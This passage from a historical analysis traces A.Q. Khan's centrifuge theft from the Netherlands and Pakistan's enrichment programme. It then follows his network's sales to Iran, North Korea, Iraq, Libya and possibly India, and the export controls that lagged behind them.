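The Dutch government sent parliament a version of the working group's report on 29 February 1980. According to this version, the working group could not prove that Khan deliberately took secret data or passed them to a foreign power, but considered it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in setting up a pilot plant. These passages appear in *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, part of Kernenergie in Nederland's online chronicle of the Dutch nuclear industry.

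For 25 years, the official Dutch account understated how modern the stolen technology was. Officials knew by July 1979 that Khan had had access to the 4-M, but the public version of their report left this out, and members of parliament did not learn of it. The Dutch radio programme Argos obtained the secret report and revealed the omission in January 2005. Until then, according to the programme's press release, kept by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), people had assumed that Khan stole outdated designs. The government released the 1979 text that December, according to the page for the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005).

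The Dutch prosecution of Khan also failed. The justice ministry announced a criminal investigation in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, saying it could not get him extradited anyway. On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The case rested on two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, not on the blueprints. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons.

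Prosecutors decided in June 1986 not to prosecute Khan again, because the events were too long ago. Laufer adds that they saw no way to serve him a summons in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken. The Netherlands declared him unwelcome, but he kept visiting, sometimes secretly and at least three times with official permission on humanitarian grounds, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. The criminal file has since disappeared. Inspectors of the state archives concluded in 2005 that officials had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

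### From the first laboratory to weapons-grade uranium

Pakistan was already trying to enrich uranium when Khan came home. The Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC) had begun a project in 1974 under Bashiruddin Mahmood, a nuclear engineer. A group under the physicist Ghulam Dastagir Alam was soon experimenting with centrifuges. Khan joined the work in 1976 and quarrelled with the PAEC's leaders. In July Bhutto gave him control of enrichment, independently of the PAEC, and on 31 July Khan founded the Engineering Research Laboratory, with its site at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi.

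| Date | Milestone | Years since Khan's return |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | Khan founds the laboratory | 0.6 |
| 4 April 1978 | First enrichment | 2.3 |
| By April 1979 | American intelligence learns of a newly commissioned plant at Kahuta | 3.3 |
| May 1981 | President Zia ul-Haq renames the laboratory after Khan; Laufer describes the plant as operational | 5.4 |
| Mid-1980s | Enough HEU for a weapon | about 9–10 |
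| Mid-1980s to mid-1990s | The P-2 replaces the P-1 | about 9–20 |

The early dates come from Laufer. By those dates, first enrichment came about two years and four months after Khan's return, or two years and eight months after Pakistan began buying parts in August 1975. For HEU, Laufer gives only the mid-1980s, while Pakistani accounts put the laboratory's first production in 1985.

The time Pakistan took to build a working plant is less certain, because it depends on what counts as working. It would be a little over three years if commissioning a plant in 1979 is enough, and nine or ten if the plant had to produce weapons material steadily. Pakistan took much longer to get from its first enriched uranium to enough for a bomb than it had taken to produce the first.

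In 1964 Levin and colleagues forecast nine years for a class Z country, such as Pakistan, that had a good design and foreign help. Nine years from Khan's return is the end of 1984. The forecast turned out well, considering that they had never seen a country attempt this. But the agreement may be partly luck, because this is only one case and they had expected such a country to buy finished centrifuges, while Pakistan had to build its own.

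### Buying what the drawings did not supply

Pakistan began seeking centrifuge equipment before it had a design director, a laboratory or, as far as anyone knows, a complete set of drawings. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for the electrical equipment that controls centrifuge motors. Purchases increased over the following years, many of them from Dutch companies that Khan knew.

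Some of the orders were very large. The Dutch report of 1980 mentioned 6,500 tubes of a special hard steel for a centrifuge project in Pakistan but did not identify the supplier. According to an American diplomatic cable in the collection of the National Security Archive, a law student at the university in Tilburg wrote in the university newspaper that a local manufacturer had delivered 6,200 of them in 1976 without an export licence. A laboratory experiment would not need that many tubes. Pakistan was buying for a production plant two years before its first machines enriched anything, which saved time unless the design later changed and the tubes were wasted.

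FDO also kept dealing with Khan after he left the company. A lawyer who had acted for FDO recalled that the criminal inquiry concerned components it had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly there on holiday. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB*, a collection of papers released under the Dutch freedom of information law, lists a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan.

Khan's letters show that he needed more than the drawings. By mid-1977 he had been home for eighteen months and had the blueprints, a laboratory and the prime minister's support, but he was still asking Veerman for photographs of secret items and a former colleague for details of particular components. According to Pakistani accounts, Alam reviewed the blueprints in 1976 and found them incomplete and in places wrong. Between 1976 and 1978 the laboratory reportedly struggled with missing parts and with the mathematics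 of keeping a spinning rotor stable.

Pakistan gradually learned to do more for itself. In 1978 the laboratory was getting its first prototypes to run. In 1987 it began to publish papers on centrifuge design, including one that Khan co-wrote on how to balance rotors. Laufer judges that the papers show competence in many aspects of design and operation. They also covered a faster type of machine with a steel rotor, so by then the laboratory was well into the work that led to the P-2.

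Pakistan still depended on foreign supplies. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, argue that its industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help, and that even in 2006 its weapons programme relied on imported spare parts, special materials and instruments. This is hard to reconcile with Kemp's view that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge unaided, but Pakistan is a poor test of that view because it never had to try. European suppliers were willing to sell, and the government was in a hurry, so it bought parts that its own workshops might have managed to make in a few more years.

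### Export lists that trailed the orders

India's test had already made suppliers more careful. An article from the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, explains that India had benefited from foreign technical help and lax export rules. After the test, suppliers suspended the help and tightened the rules, and Canada cut off fuel for Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi. Pakistan, which had tested nothing, now faced obstacles that India had not.

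The main exporting countries also began to coordinate their rules, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and published common guidelines in 1978. By then Pakistan had been buying for more than two years. The guidelines covered centrifuges and equipment made specially for enrichment. They were less effective for goods such as steel tubes and electrical power supplies, because an exporter could argue that these had ordinary uses, and officials then had to show otherwise. Exporting countries agreed on a more detailed list of centrifuge parts in 1984, but they had no common controls on dual-use goods (equipment and materials with both civilian and weapons uses) until 1992.

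Each extension of the export control lists restricted something Pakistan had already been able to buy. Governments learned what a centrifuge programme needs partly by watching Pakistan's, so the lists were bound to lag behind the first buyer. They could still make replacement parts harder to get, which mattered because the plant was always short of them.

Prosecutions under the older rules achieved little. Dutch courts acquitted the tube manufacturer in September 1984 and FDO in November. In July 1985 a court sentenced Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan's, to twelve months in prison for illegal exports. He was still doing business with Khan's circle decades later.

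### Washington looks away

In April 1979 the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan after American intelligence learned of the plant at Kahuta. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States then needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. Laufer writes that this ensured there would be no meaningful sanctions, and that this policy became firmer after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980.

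Congress allowed aid to resume in 1981. In 1985 it passed the Pressler amendment, which made aid conditional on the president certifying every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. The test was lenient, because a country can stockpile weapons-grade uranium for years without assembling a device. Presidents certified this until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) counts the policy of those years among several failed attempts to reconcile nonproliferation with other American aims in Pakistan.

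The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again* points out that American intelligence tracked Khan for more than two decades while the government made little attempt to break up his network. One reason to keep watching him was that an arrest would have deprived the CIA of a good view of the programme. But watching him was less useful than it seemed, because according to Laufer, Western intelligence services apparently missed when Khan began buying parts to resell in the mid-1980s.

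American leniency cannot explain how Pakistan learned to enrich uranium, because the first enrichment came a year before the aid cut and twenty months before the invasion. The leniency came while Kahuta was growing from a new plant into a source of bomb material and needed steady imports. Firm pressure then might have delayed the HEU, but nobody has a good estimate of how long. Pakistan's leaders, with a nuclear-armed India next door, might well have accepted sanctions rather than stop.

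### Who built it?

Khan took most of the credit. In 1987 he told an Indian journalist that Pakistan could build nuclear weapons. Albright and Hinderstein describe how he carefully cultivated his image and became an almost legendary figure at home by the 1990s. His accusers abroad have often also considered him important. In a Dutch parliamentary debate in January 2006, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Affaire-Khan* (2006), one member called it a fact that Pakistan had the bomb thanks to Khan's espionage.

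Alam's supporters give a different account, in which his group had designed a centrifuge and got it spinning by April 1976, before Khan had a laboratory. They say Alam and the mathematician Tasneem Shah then worked out the rotor equations at Kahuta and designed the P-1, while Khan supervised. Alam served as design director until 1981, when he and Khan fell out. In 1998, Alam told a Pakistani newspaper that Khan had confided a plan to sell the technology to an Arab country. Laufer cites a report that an unnamed Arab country approached Khan in the early 1980s, which gives the story a little support.

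Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Alam spoke about two weeks after Pakistan's nuclear tests, when the PAEC and Khan's laboratory were competing for credit, and he had a long-standing quarrel with Khan. The machines are better evidence. When inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges, copied from Pakistan's, in February 2003, they recognised an obviously Dutch design that someone had modified in distinctive ways. The Dutch features show that Alam's group did not design the P-1 from scratch, and the modifications suggest that Khan's blueprints needed work. Khan contributed the drawings and the list of suppliers, which probably saved Pakistan years. Turning these into a working centrifuge required other people, some of whom had started before he arrived.

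The Dutch member of parliament was claiming too much in any case, because a bomb requires more than enriched uranium. The PAEC, not Khan's laboratory, developed Pakistan's first generation of weapons. China also helped. Libya later handed over weapon documents it had obtained from Khan's network. Albright and Hinderstein regard them as striking confirmation of reports that China gave Pakistan, including Khan's laboratory, significant help with weapons in the early 1980s. Laufer adds that in those years Khan acquired the blueprints of a bomb China had tested in 1966.

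This help came too late to explain the enrichment of 1978, and the documents concern weapons, not centrifuges. Khan later claimed that China had also supplied weapons-grade uranium in 1982. If so, Pakistan may have had material for a bomb before Kahuta could make any, and the date when it could first have built a weapon would be a poor guide to how well the plant was working.

### Spare machines and old contacts

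The move to the P-2 left Khan with a stock of P-1 components that Pakistan no longer needed. He seems to have added to it deliberately. Laufer reports that in the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as the Pakistani programme required. Khan also knew from ten years' experience which companies would sell what, and a customer could not learn that from drawings.

The export business used the same channels as the import business, in reverse. *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005) traces the export business to one part of the procurement network that had supplied Pakistan in the 1970s and 1980s. The suppliers also had reason to want new customers, since Pakistan's orders would not keep growing forever.

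The 1987 technical papers contained material that Western governments would have classified, and their authors were openly contemptuous of Western controls. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that the papers also served as an advertisement. Iran became Khan's first major customer that year.

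## Sales to Iran and North Korea, 1987–2002

Iran turned to Khan's suppliers after years of failing to buy nuclear technology openly. Its contracts with Western companies from before the 1979 revolution, worth about $10 billion, were never completed. In the mid-1980s the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) tried without success to find a company to finish its power reactor at Bushehr and to get research reactors from four countries. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), Iranian officials told inspectors that their government then decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market. The inspectors could not tell whether parts of the programme had been meant for fuel or for weapons.

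### A one-page offer

The AEOI began its centrifuge work in 1985 by searching the published literature. In the Playboy article *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, the arms control analyst Pollack (2012) dates Iran's first contact with Khan's circle to the same year, through employees of a German company that did a lot of business with Khan. On 28 February 1987 the head of the AEOI wrote to the prime minister about the purchase and asked for complete confidentiality. The prime minister endorsed it on 5 March.

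In 2005 Iranian officials showed inspectors a handwritten page from 1987 listing what the sellers had offered. Nobody has identified who wrote it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) gives the items: a dismantled centrifuge with its drawings, the drawings and calculations for a "complete plant", materials for 2,000 machines, the equipment for a workshop, and the means to turn enriched uranium back into metal and cast it.

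Iranian officials say they bought only a small part of this from the network. They say the network delivered drawings, specifications and some components of one or two dismantled P-1 centrifuges, and that the AEOI bought other items on the list directly from manufacturers. They showed inspectors delivery papers for most of those direct purchases. By 2007 the IAEA had concluded that their account of the 1987 purchase was consistent with its other information, including interviews with members of the network.

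Pollack puts the price at a few million dollars, which Khan split with his partners. In a letter to his wife in December 2003, as the Pakistani authorities closed in on him, Khan wrote that he "must have got money for it ($1 million)".

Many of the papers Iran received dated from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, according to the IAEA (2005). Khan had left the Netherlands in 1975, so Iran was getting more than copies of what he stole there. Some of the papers came from the years when Pakistan's engineers were finding the mistakes in his blueprints, and they may well have included the corrections, which would have given Iran a better starting point than Pakistan had.

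The bundle also contained a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into shapes for a weapon, though it did not give their dimensions. Iranian officials said the sellers had included it without being asked. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Iran had used it, but called its presence there "a matter of concern".

### Another customer's order

According to Iran, the AEOI had no contact with the network for the next six years, until the sellers approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993. Members of the network gave a different account, and inspectors never confirmed who had approached whom.

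Libya had originally ordered most of the goods. By Pollack's account, Libya struck a deal with Khan in 1991, but United Nations sanctions the following year made delivery too difficult. This left the network with a large order it could not deliver, which gives some support to the Iranian claim that the sellers approached Iran first.

Two shipments with components for 500 P-1 centrifuges reached Iran in March 1994 and July 1996. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) notes that they came with a set of P-1 drawings that apparently duplicated the set from 1987.

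The P-1 parts Iran received were poor. To compensate, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings for the P-2, a better centrifuge, at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Key members of the network confirmed this. The drawings lacked the specifications a workshop would need to make the parts. In 1997 the network also had to replace a batch of one P-1 component because the first batch had been so bad.

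Kemp, whom Pollack interviewed, believes the network was "consciously selling junk": rejected drawings, disused or broken parts, and odds and ends passed off as centrifuge components. The inspectors' samples fit at least part of this account. The imported parts carried uranium particles, some enriched to about 70%, far above anything Iran admitted to making. Samples from another country's purchases later supported Iran's explanation that most of the highly enriched uranium had arrived on the parts. If so, some of what Khan sold had probably already been used in Pakistan.

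Khan does not seem to have thought this mattered. In a 2004 statement to the Pakistani authorities, he wrote that he had never seriously believed the Iranians or the Libyans "were capable of mastering this technology". He had a motive to say so, since he was accused of spreading it, but the way he sold them goods was also consistent with believing it.

This time Iran consulted the network as well as buying parts from it. Iranian officials met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999, and some of the meetings were about technical problems. By their own account, they had not asked anyone about such problems in the first six years.

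### Twelve years to a first test

Pakistan enriched uranium two years and four months after Khan returned home. Iran had better documents but took about twelve years just to put UF6 into a centrifuge. The dates below are those Iranian officials gave the IAEA.

| Date | Step | Years since the 1987 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Centrifuge testing begins at a research centre in Tehran | 1 |
| 1994 and 1996 | Parts for 500 P-1 machines arrive | 7–9 |
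| 1996 | The network hands over P-2 drawings | 9 |
| 1999 | First UF6 goes into a centrifuge | 12 |
| 2001 | Construction begins at Natanz | 14 |
| 2002 | Tests with UF6 in up to 19 machines | 15 |

The war with Iraq explains little of the delay. Iran bought the drawings in the war's seventh year, and the delay lasted another eleven years after the fighting ended in August 1988.

Lack of money is a better explanation, because Iran had cities to rebuild after the war and oil prices were low. But the AEOI was spending on other nuclear work in the same years. In 1991 it imported uranium in several forms, including 1,000 kg of UF6, and opened talks with a foreign supplier about a plant to make more. From 1993 it was testing laser enrichment equipment, also bought abroad. Some of that money could have gone to centrifuges.

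Low priority is the explanation that best fits Iran's slow progress in the early years. Iranian officials say that between 1987 and 1993 the centrifuge project had three researchers, who were trying to understand how the machines behave, assemble them and make components in Iran. The Oak Ridge team of 1960, which was up to five times as large, needed 15 months to do this and run a cascade. Three people without outside help would have been slow even if nothing had gone wrong.

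Technical problems account for much of the period from 1993 to 1999. The AEOI still could not produce good components or build a P-1 centrifuge that ran reliably. Inspectors checked the questions its staff had asked the network, and these support this explanation, as does the compensation Iran received after complaining about faulty parts.

Staffing stayed low until 1997, and in about 1998 a university in Tehran began additional theoretical and experimental studies. Machines were passing tests by the end of the decade. Iran ran its first test with uranium about two years after expanding the effort, which is close to Pakistan's time. This suggests that low priority was the main reason Iran took twelve years to get there. The comparison is not quite fair, because by 1997 the Iranians had a decade of failures to learn from and 500 sets of parts to practise on.

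Iran's account of three people working in a laboratory should also be treated with caution, because a country accused of hurrying towards a bomb has a motive to understate its effort. The IAEA said only that Iran's statements about the early years were "not inconsistent" with its findings. It was still asking about the Physics Research Centre in Tehran, which had bought high-vacuum equipment and tried to buy other goods that could be used for enrichment. The centre's former head said that the equipment was for a university. If he was not telling the truth, Iran may have had a second, better-staffed effort. Technical trouble would then have to explain much more of the delay, because the work took just as long with more people.

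Iranian officials said that nobody worked on the P-2 drawings until 2002, partly because the AEOI could not yet make even the simpler P-1. A contractor then judged that Iran could not manufacture the P-2's steel rotor, so he designed a shorter one made of carbon composite. He built seven and tested them without uranium. In 2004 the IAEA doubted that he could have done this so soon after first seeing the drawings and suspected earlier work, but by 2007 it had found no credible evidence of any.

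The tests were small. Iranian officials said they had fed 1.9 kg of imported UF6 into centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, an AEOI workshop, and had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2%. Reaching even 1.2% would take about four machines in series at a separation factor of 1.3, so the tests with 19 machines were probably trials of a small cascade.

### Natanz

By then the AEOI was building facilities for far more centrifuges. It had considered three sites before choosing Natanz, in central Iran, where construction began in 2001. A pilot plant was to hold about 1,000 centrifuges and the main plant more than 50,000 P-1s. At 2 to 2.5 SWU a year each, 50,000 machines would produce 100,000 to 125,000 SWU a year, not quite enough to fuel one large reactor.

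To build the centrifuges, the AEOI bought more vacuum equipment and special metals abroad. Workshops inside Iran, most of them owned by military industry organisations, made components. Iran decided to build a centrifuge plant before it had tested more than a few machines with uranium, much as Pakistan had ordered thousands of steel tubes in 1976.

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz. The IAEA began asking questions that month, and in December outside analysts identified the site as a centrifuge plant. Iranian officials acknowledged two enrichment plants there in February 2003.

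Building the plants in secret did not necessarily break the inspection rules. Under the version Iran then followed, a government did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The undeclared tests with UF6 clearly did break the rules, and Iranian officials tried to hide them. They blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg of UF6, and renovated part of the Kalaye workshop before inspectors could take samples there.

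Iranian officials at first said that their centrifuge work had begun in 1997 and was based on published literature and computer simulation. The IAEA's centrifuge experts examined the machines and concluded that Iran could not have developed them that way. In August 2003 the officials admitted that Iran had decided to start the program in 1985 and had received centrifuge drawings in 1987.

### What North Korea received

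No inspectors have traced North Korea's purchases in this way, so the evidence consists mainly of statements by people with interests to protect. In a February 2004 speech, President George W. Bush said that Khan and his associates had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with centrifuge designs and components, and in some cases complete centrifuges, but he did not specify which country received what (quoted in Kerr 2004, *Pakistan Aided Iran With Centrifuge Technology*).

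Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan confessed, wrote in his 2006 memoir, *In the Line of Fire*, that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges. He added that Khan had also supplied a flow meter and special oils, and had coached North Koreans in the technology. This is the strongest statement about the transfers, because Musharraf had access to the interrogation results and was admitting something embarrassing to his country. But he also had a motive to blame Khan alone and spare the army he had commanded.

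Two dozen centrifuges would be very useful as models to copy, but too few to be useful as an enrichment plant. Even if all of them were P-2s, they would produce under 150 SWU a year, enough for less than 30 kg of reactor fuel. The coaching would supply some of what Iran's three researchers lacked.

Khan's own statements are weaker evidence. In the 2003 letter to his wife, he wrote that a general had directed him to give North Korea "some drawings and machines". Pollack reports that Khan told a senior general that he had supplied the North Koreans in the 1980s, but that they could not use what they had bought. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The A.Q. Khan Network and its Fourth Customer* (2012), a summary of a talk by Pollack, Khan gave his interrogators at least three versions of how his network had operated and blamed different people in each. He did not consistently deny the transfers,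 and he excused them by saying that North Korea already had plutonium and did not need enriched uranium for a weapon.

In April 2003 the authorities stopped a French ship carrying 22 tonnes of aluminium tubing from Germany, intended for North Korea. A German court later convicted the exporter. The tubes were suitable for the outer casings of a centrifuge like the P-2, and the order was for many more than two dozen machines. The seizure is good evidence that North Korea planned to build a centrifuge plant, but it does not show who supplied the design.

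In October 2002, half a year before the seizure, an American delegation led by James Kelly of the State Department went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. The Americans said afterwards that a senior official had admitted it. The North Korean government later denied both the programme and the admission. In November the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough HEU for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade.

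By February 2007 American intelligence had become less certain. Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, told a Senate committee that he had high confidence that the country had bought materials for a large programme, but only moderate confidence that such a programme existed. He had kept the claim about purchases and weakened the claim about a plant, though some critics took this as a retraction. The evidence supports his distinction, because shipments can show what a country is buying but not whether its machines run. The 2002 accusation was therefore too confident about the plant, but it was not invented. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a hall of centrifuges that resembled the P-2.

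### Missiles or cash

In the mid-1990s Khan's laboratory was buying ballistic missiles from North Korea. Pollack reports that Khan later admitted sending centrifuges and other equipment as partial payment. On this account, each country gave the other something it could not easily get elsewhere. Such a barter is plausible because India had missiles, Pakistan needed some that could reach Indian cities, and by 1996 Pakistan was dangerously short of foreign currency.

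Musharraf flatly denied this in his memoir, writing that the missile agreement was between the two governments, that Pakistan paid in cash, and that the deal included no nuclear technology. If he was right, Khan supplied the centrifuges privately.

In his 2003 letter, Khan gave a third version. He alleged that in the late 1990s a top Pakistani general accepted $3 million from North Korea, through Khan, and then told him to supply the drawings and machines. In 2011 the *Washington Post* published what appeared to be a letter from a North Korean official to Khan, dated July 1998, about a payment of that size to an army chief and a smaller one to another officer. Both officers denied the allegation, and Pakistani officials called the letter a forgery. The newspaper got the letter from Khan through a British journalist, so it cannot independently confirm his story.

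The accounts are more compatible than they sound. The writer of the 1998 letter asks for the nuclear goods to be sent back on the plane that had delivered missile parts. If the letter is genuine, the missile trade provided the contacts and transport, while bribes secured permission. Pakistan could also have paid for some missiles in cash and for others in centrifuges. Nobody has produced financial records that would settle the question. The barter story has the most support, since Khan admitted to it and the missiles certainly arrived, while the bribery story depends on Khan and a document he supplied.

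### Iraq asks for a sample

Khan and his associates sometimes failed to make a sale. In the late 1980s they approached South Africa, which already had its own centrifuge programme. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claims to have turned down a written offer in 2001. The best-documented failed offer was to Iraq, which had begun building centrifuges the same year Iran bought its first drawings.

Soon after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a man claiming to represent Khan promised Iraqi officials an atomic bomb in about three years for $150 million. The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010) describes a letter from the same time, attributed to a business associate of Khan's, that offered Iraq a way past the technical hurdles. The letter said Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million. A memo dated 6 October 1990, available in translation from the Wilson Center Digital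 Archive (1990), relays an offer from Khan to help Iraq enrich uranium and make a weapon.

Iraq did not turn Khan down, although many accounts say it refused because it feared a trap. Iraqi officials did worry about a trap, and one noted a possible "sting operation" in the margin of a paper, but they asked for sample drawings to prove that Khan could deliver. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* adds that the weapons group under the physicist Jaafar Dhia Jaafar took the offer seriously and was most interested in help with weapon design. The war that began in January 1991 cut the discussion short.

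In 1995, United Nations inspectors found papers describing a 1990 offer of nuclear weapons designs to Iraq. Albright and Hinderstein (2004), in *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990*, write only that the papers "may indicate" an offer by Khan, because it came through a middleman. The Pakistani government denied the story when it leaked in 1998. Khan's dealings with other customers make his involvement easier to believe.

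Jaafar's group could be selective about centrifuges because by 1990 Iraq had better help than Khan was giving Iran. Its engineers had begun in 1987 with the design that Jesse Beams published decades earlier, and they ran into problems like his. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* describes a machine that vibrated badly and used a lot of power. By early 1988, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, Iraq was having trouble with both the test machines and the manufacture of components.

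The Iraqis went to German companies and, through them, to German engineers. One was Bruno Stemmler, a former employee of MAN Technologie, Urenco's partner firm. Another was Karl-Heinz Schaab, who ran a small company. According to exportcontrols.info, he had become frustrated that he could not get steady work from German firms, and he hoped Iraq would place continuous orders that used his skills. In 1999 a German court convicted Schaab of treason for supplying secret documents on an advanced type of centrifuge.

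Iraq used the Germans' drawings to switch to a Zippe-type centrifuge in mid-1988. By 1990, about three years after the programme began and about two after the change of design, it had run single test machines with UF6. That was as fast as Pakistan and far faster than Iran. Both Iraq and Iran had drawings, but Iraq also had engineers who had built such machines and were willing to come and explain what was going wrong. Their help does not fully explain Iraq's speed, because Iraq also had more money and a government that wanted results quickly.

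Iraq had no working centrifuge cascade when the war stopped its programme in 1991, and it had put more effort into separating isotopes with electromagnets than into centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* reports that the whole enrichment programme was expected to produce large amounts of HEU by the mid-1990s. To do this with centrifuges, Iraq would have had to go from a few test machines to a production plant in about four years, which no customer of Khan's had managed.

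### The controls of 1992

After the war the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear capabilities, and on 15 April 1991 the IAEA set up an Action Team to find and dismantle them. IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared sites before the war and seen nothing wrong, but the Action Team uncovered a programme employing thousands of people. It also found that Iraq had bought much of its equipment legally or nearly so. The suppliers' lists did not cover machine tools and instruments for ordinary factories, though these also worked well in a centrifuge workshop.

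In 1991 the Nuclear Suppliers Group held its first full meeting in over a decade, and in Warsaw in April 1992 it adopted common controls on dual-use goods. Members agreed to require export licences for a list of these goods, to refuse exports that might contribute to an uninspected nuclear plant or a bomb, and to tell one another about refusals so that a buyer turned away in one country could not simply try another.

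The controls came five years after Iran received its first drawings, and they did not stop the AEOI from buying vacuum equipment and special metals abroad in the late 1990s. A few years later, its contractor tried to order tens of thousands of magnets for P-2 centrifuges, but the suppliers cancelled. The IAEA does not give their reasons, though the controls were meant to stop such orders. The cancellation suggests that the controls could do the most good against a plant, which needs thousands of each part, because large orders attract attention. A laboratory needs only a few of each and can usually find them.

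### India as the fourth customer

Khan acknowledged supplying Iran, North Korea and Libya, but investigators have long suspected a fourth recipient. Some records of the network's production did not match anything they had recovered. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation, told Pollack that members of the network spoke in code of "the fourth customer", though Heinonen did not know whom they meant.

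Pollack's candidate is India, the country against which Khan had built Pakistan's bomb. His first argument is that India, Iran and North Korea are the only countries other than Pakistan known to run centrifuges like Pakistan's, and Iran and North Korea were both Khan's customers. India started a centrifuge programme in the 1970s, made slow progress, and began experimenting with a faster type of centrifuge sometime before 1992. Its government advertised for parts in newspapers, and analysts could see from the advertisements and the documents sent to bidders that the design was very close to the German G-2, on which the P-2 was based.

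Khan's network and India's programme also had people in common. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa who supplied Khan's laboratory, also sold equipment to India's programme from the late 1980s, according to a South African court document. Musharraf wrote of a "strong probability" that India's enrichment programme had roots in Khan's Dubai network. Pollack thinks Khan could have justified such a sale to himself because India already had plutonium and Khan considered its centrifuge work hopeless. It would also have been the one sale he could never admit to in Pakistan.

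Some of the evidence that India was the network's fourth customer is solid. Dawn reported that an earlier study by the Institute for Science and International Security used the same court papers to show that a key member of the network arranged for flow meters to be made for India. Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *India Was Khan’s Fourth Customer* (2011), considers it beyond dispute that India bought from the network, and expects the further claim that India was "the fourth customer" to prove correct. However, Kumar, in *Was India A.Q. Khan’s mysterious fourth customer?*, calls the evidence "pretty thin", and Sinha, in *Playboy Magazine And AQ Khan*, suggests that there is some fiction in it.

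The resemblance between the machines is the weakest evidence of a link to Khan himself. Iraq got German centrifuge designs from German engineers without his help, and Wisser tried to sell designs to South Africa at about the time he was supplying India. India could have obtained the G-2 in the same way. The missing shipments do not point to India either. They came from a workshop that the network set up to fill Libya's order after 1997, and India's government, which advertised for centrifuge parts in newspapers, had little need of a secret source. Khan may also have kept silent because, as Lewis notes, his pardon would lapse if evidence emerged of exports to any country beyond the three he had named. That would apply to any fourth country, but it does not explain why his associates were already using a code name.

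Pollack limits his own claim in *AQ Khan and India at CEIP* (Pollack, 2012), writing that India's programme was indigenous in origin and took in foreign designs and equipment, not necessarily copying any machine exactly. On that reading, India bought from some of Khan's suppliers and may have received a version of his design from them, but nobody has shown that Khan knew. Pollack called on India's atomic energy department to say where its technology came from.

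## Libya's order and the exposure of the network, 1997–2004

Libya's government asked Khan's network for more than any other customer did. It wanted a complete enrichment plant, uranium gas to feed it, a workshop to make more centrifuges, and instructions for building a bomb. Khan had offered the government centrifuge technology as early as January 1984. The senior official who met him thought Libya lacked the people and the industry for such a project, and the government declined. This account comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008).

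Five years later the government changed its mind. In January 1991 it received some drawings and components under a new agreement with Khan, before United Nations sanctions interrupted the deal. Libyan officials felt the information was not worth what they had paid. Although Libya was more open than Iran had been, it left all these early dealings out of the written history it gave inspectors in December 2003. The inspectors learned of the dealings in 2007 from members of the network.

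### A plant by mail order

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear programme and contacted the network again. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. (Libyan papers call the P-1 and P-2 the L-1 and L-2.) The machines and parts were Pakistani surplus. At least one casing had been in service in the supplying country until 1987, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab* (May 2004).

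Two P-2 centrifuges followed in September 2000. Albright and Hinderstein report that one of them lacked the final coating that protects a centrifuge from UF6, so it could not have enriched uranium. Libya ordered 5,000 P-2s, then doubled the order and added all the piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems a plant of that size needs.

If they ran well, 10,000 P-2s would produce 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, less than half of what one large power reactor needs, and Libya had no power reactor. But Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the plant could have produced enough HEU for more than ten bombs a year. Libya later confirmed that its programme had been aimed at weapons since the mid-1980s.

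| Item | Ordered or sought | In Libya by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and parts for 200 more | The 20 machines, the parts and three unfinished cascades |
| P-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | 2 samples and many boxes of parts, but no rotating parts |
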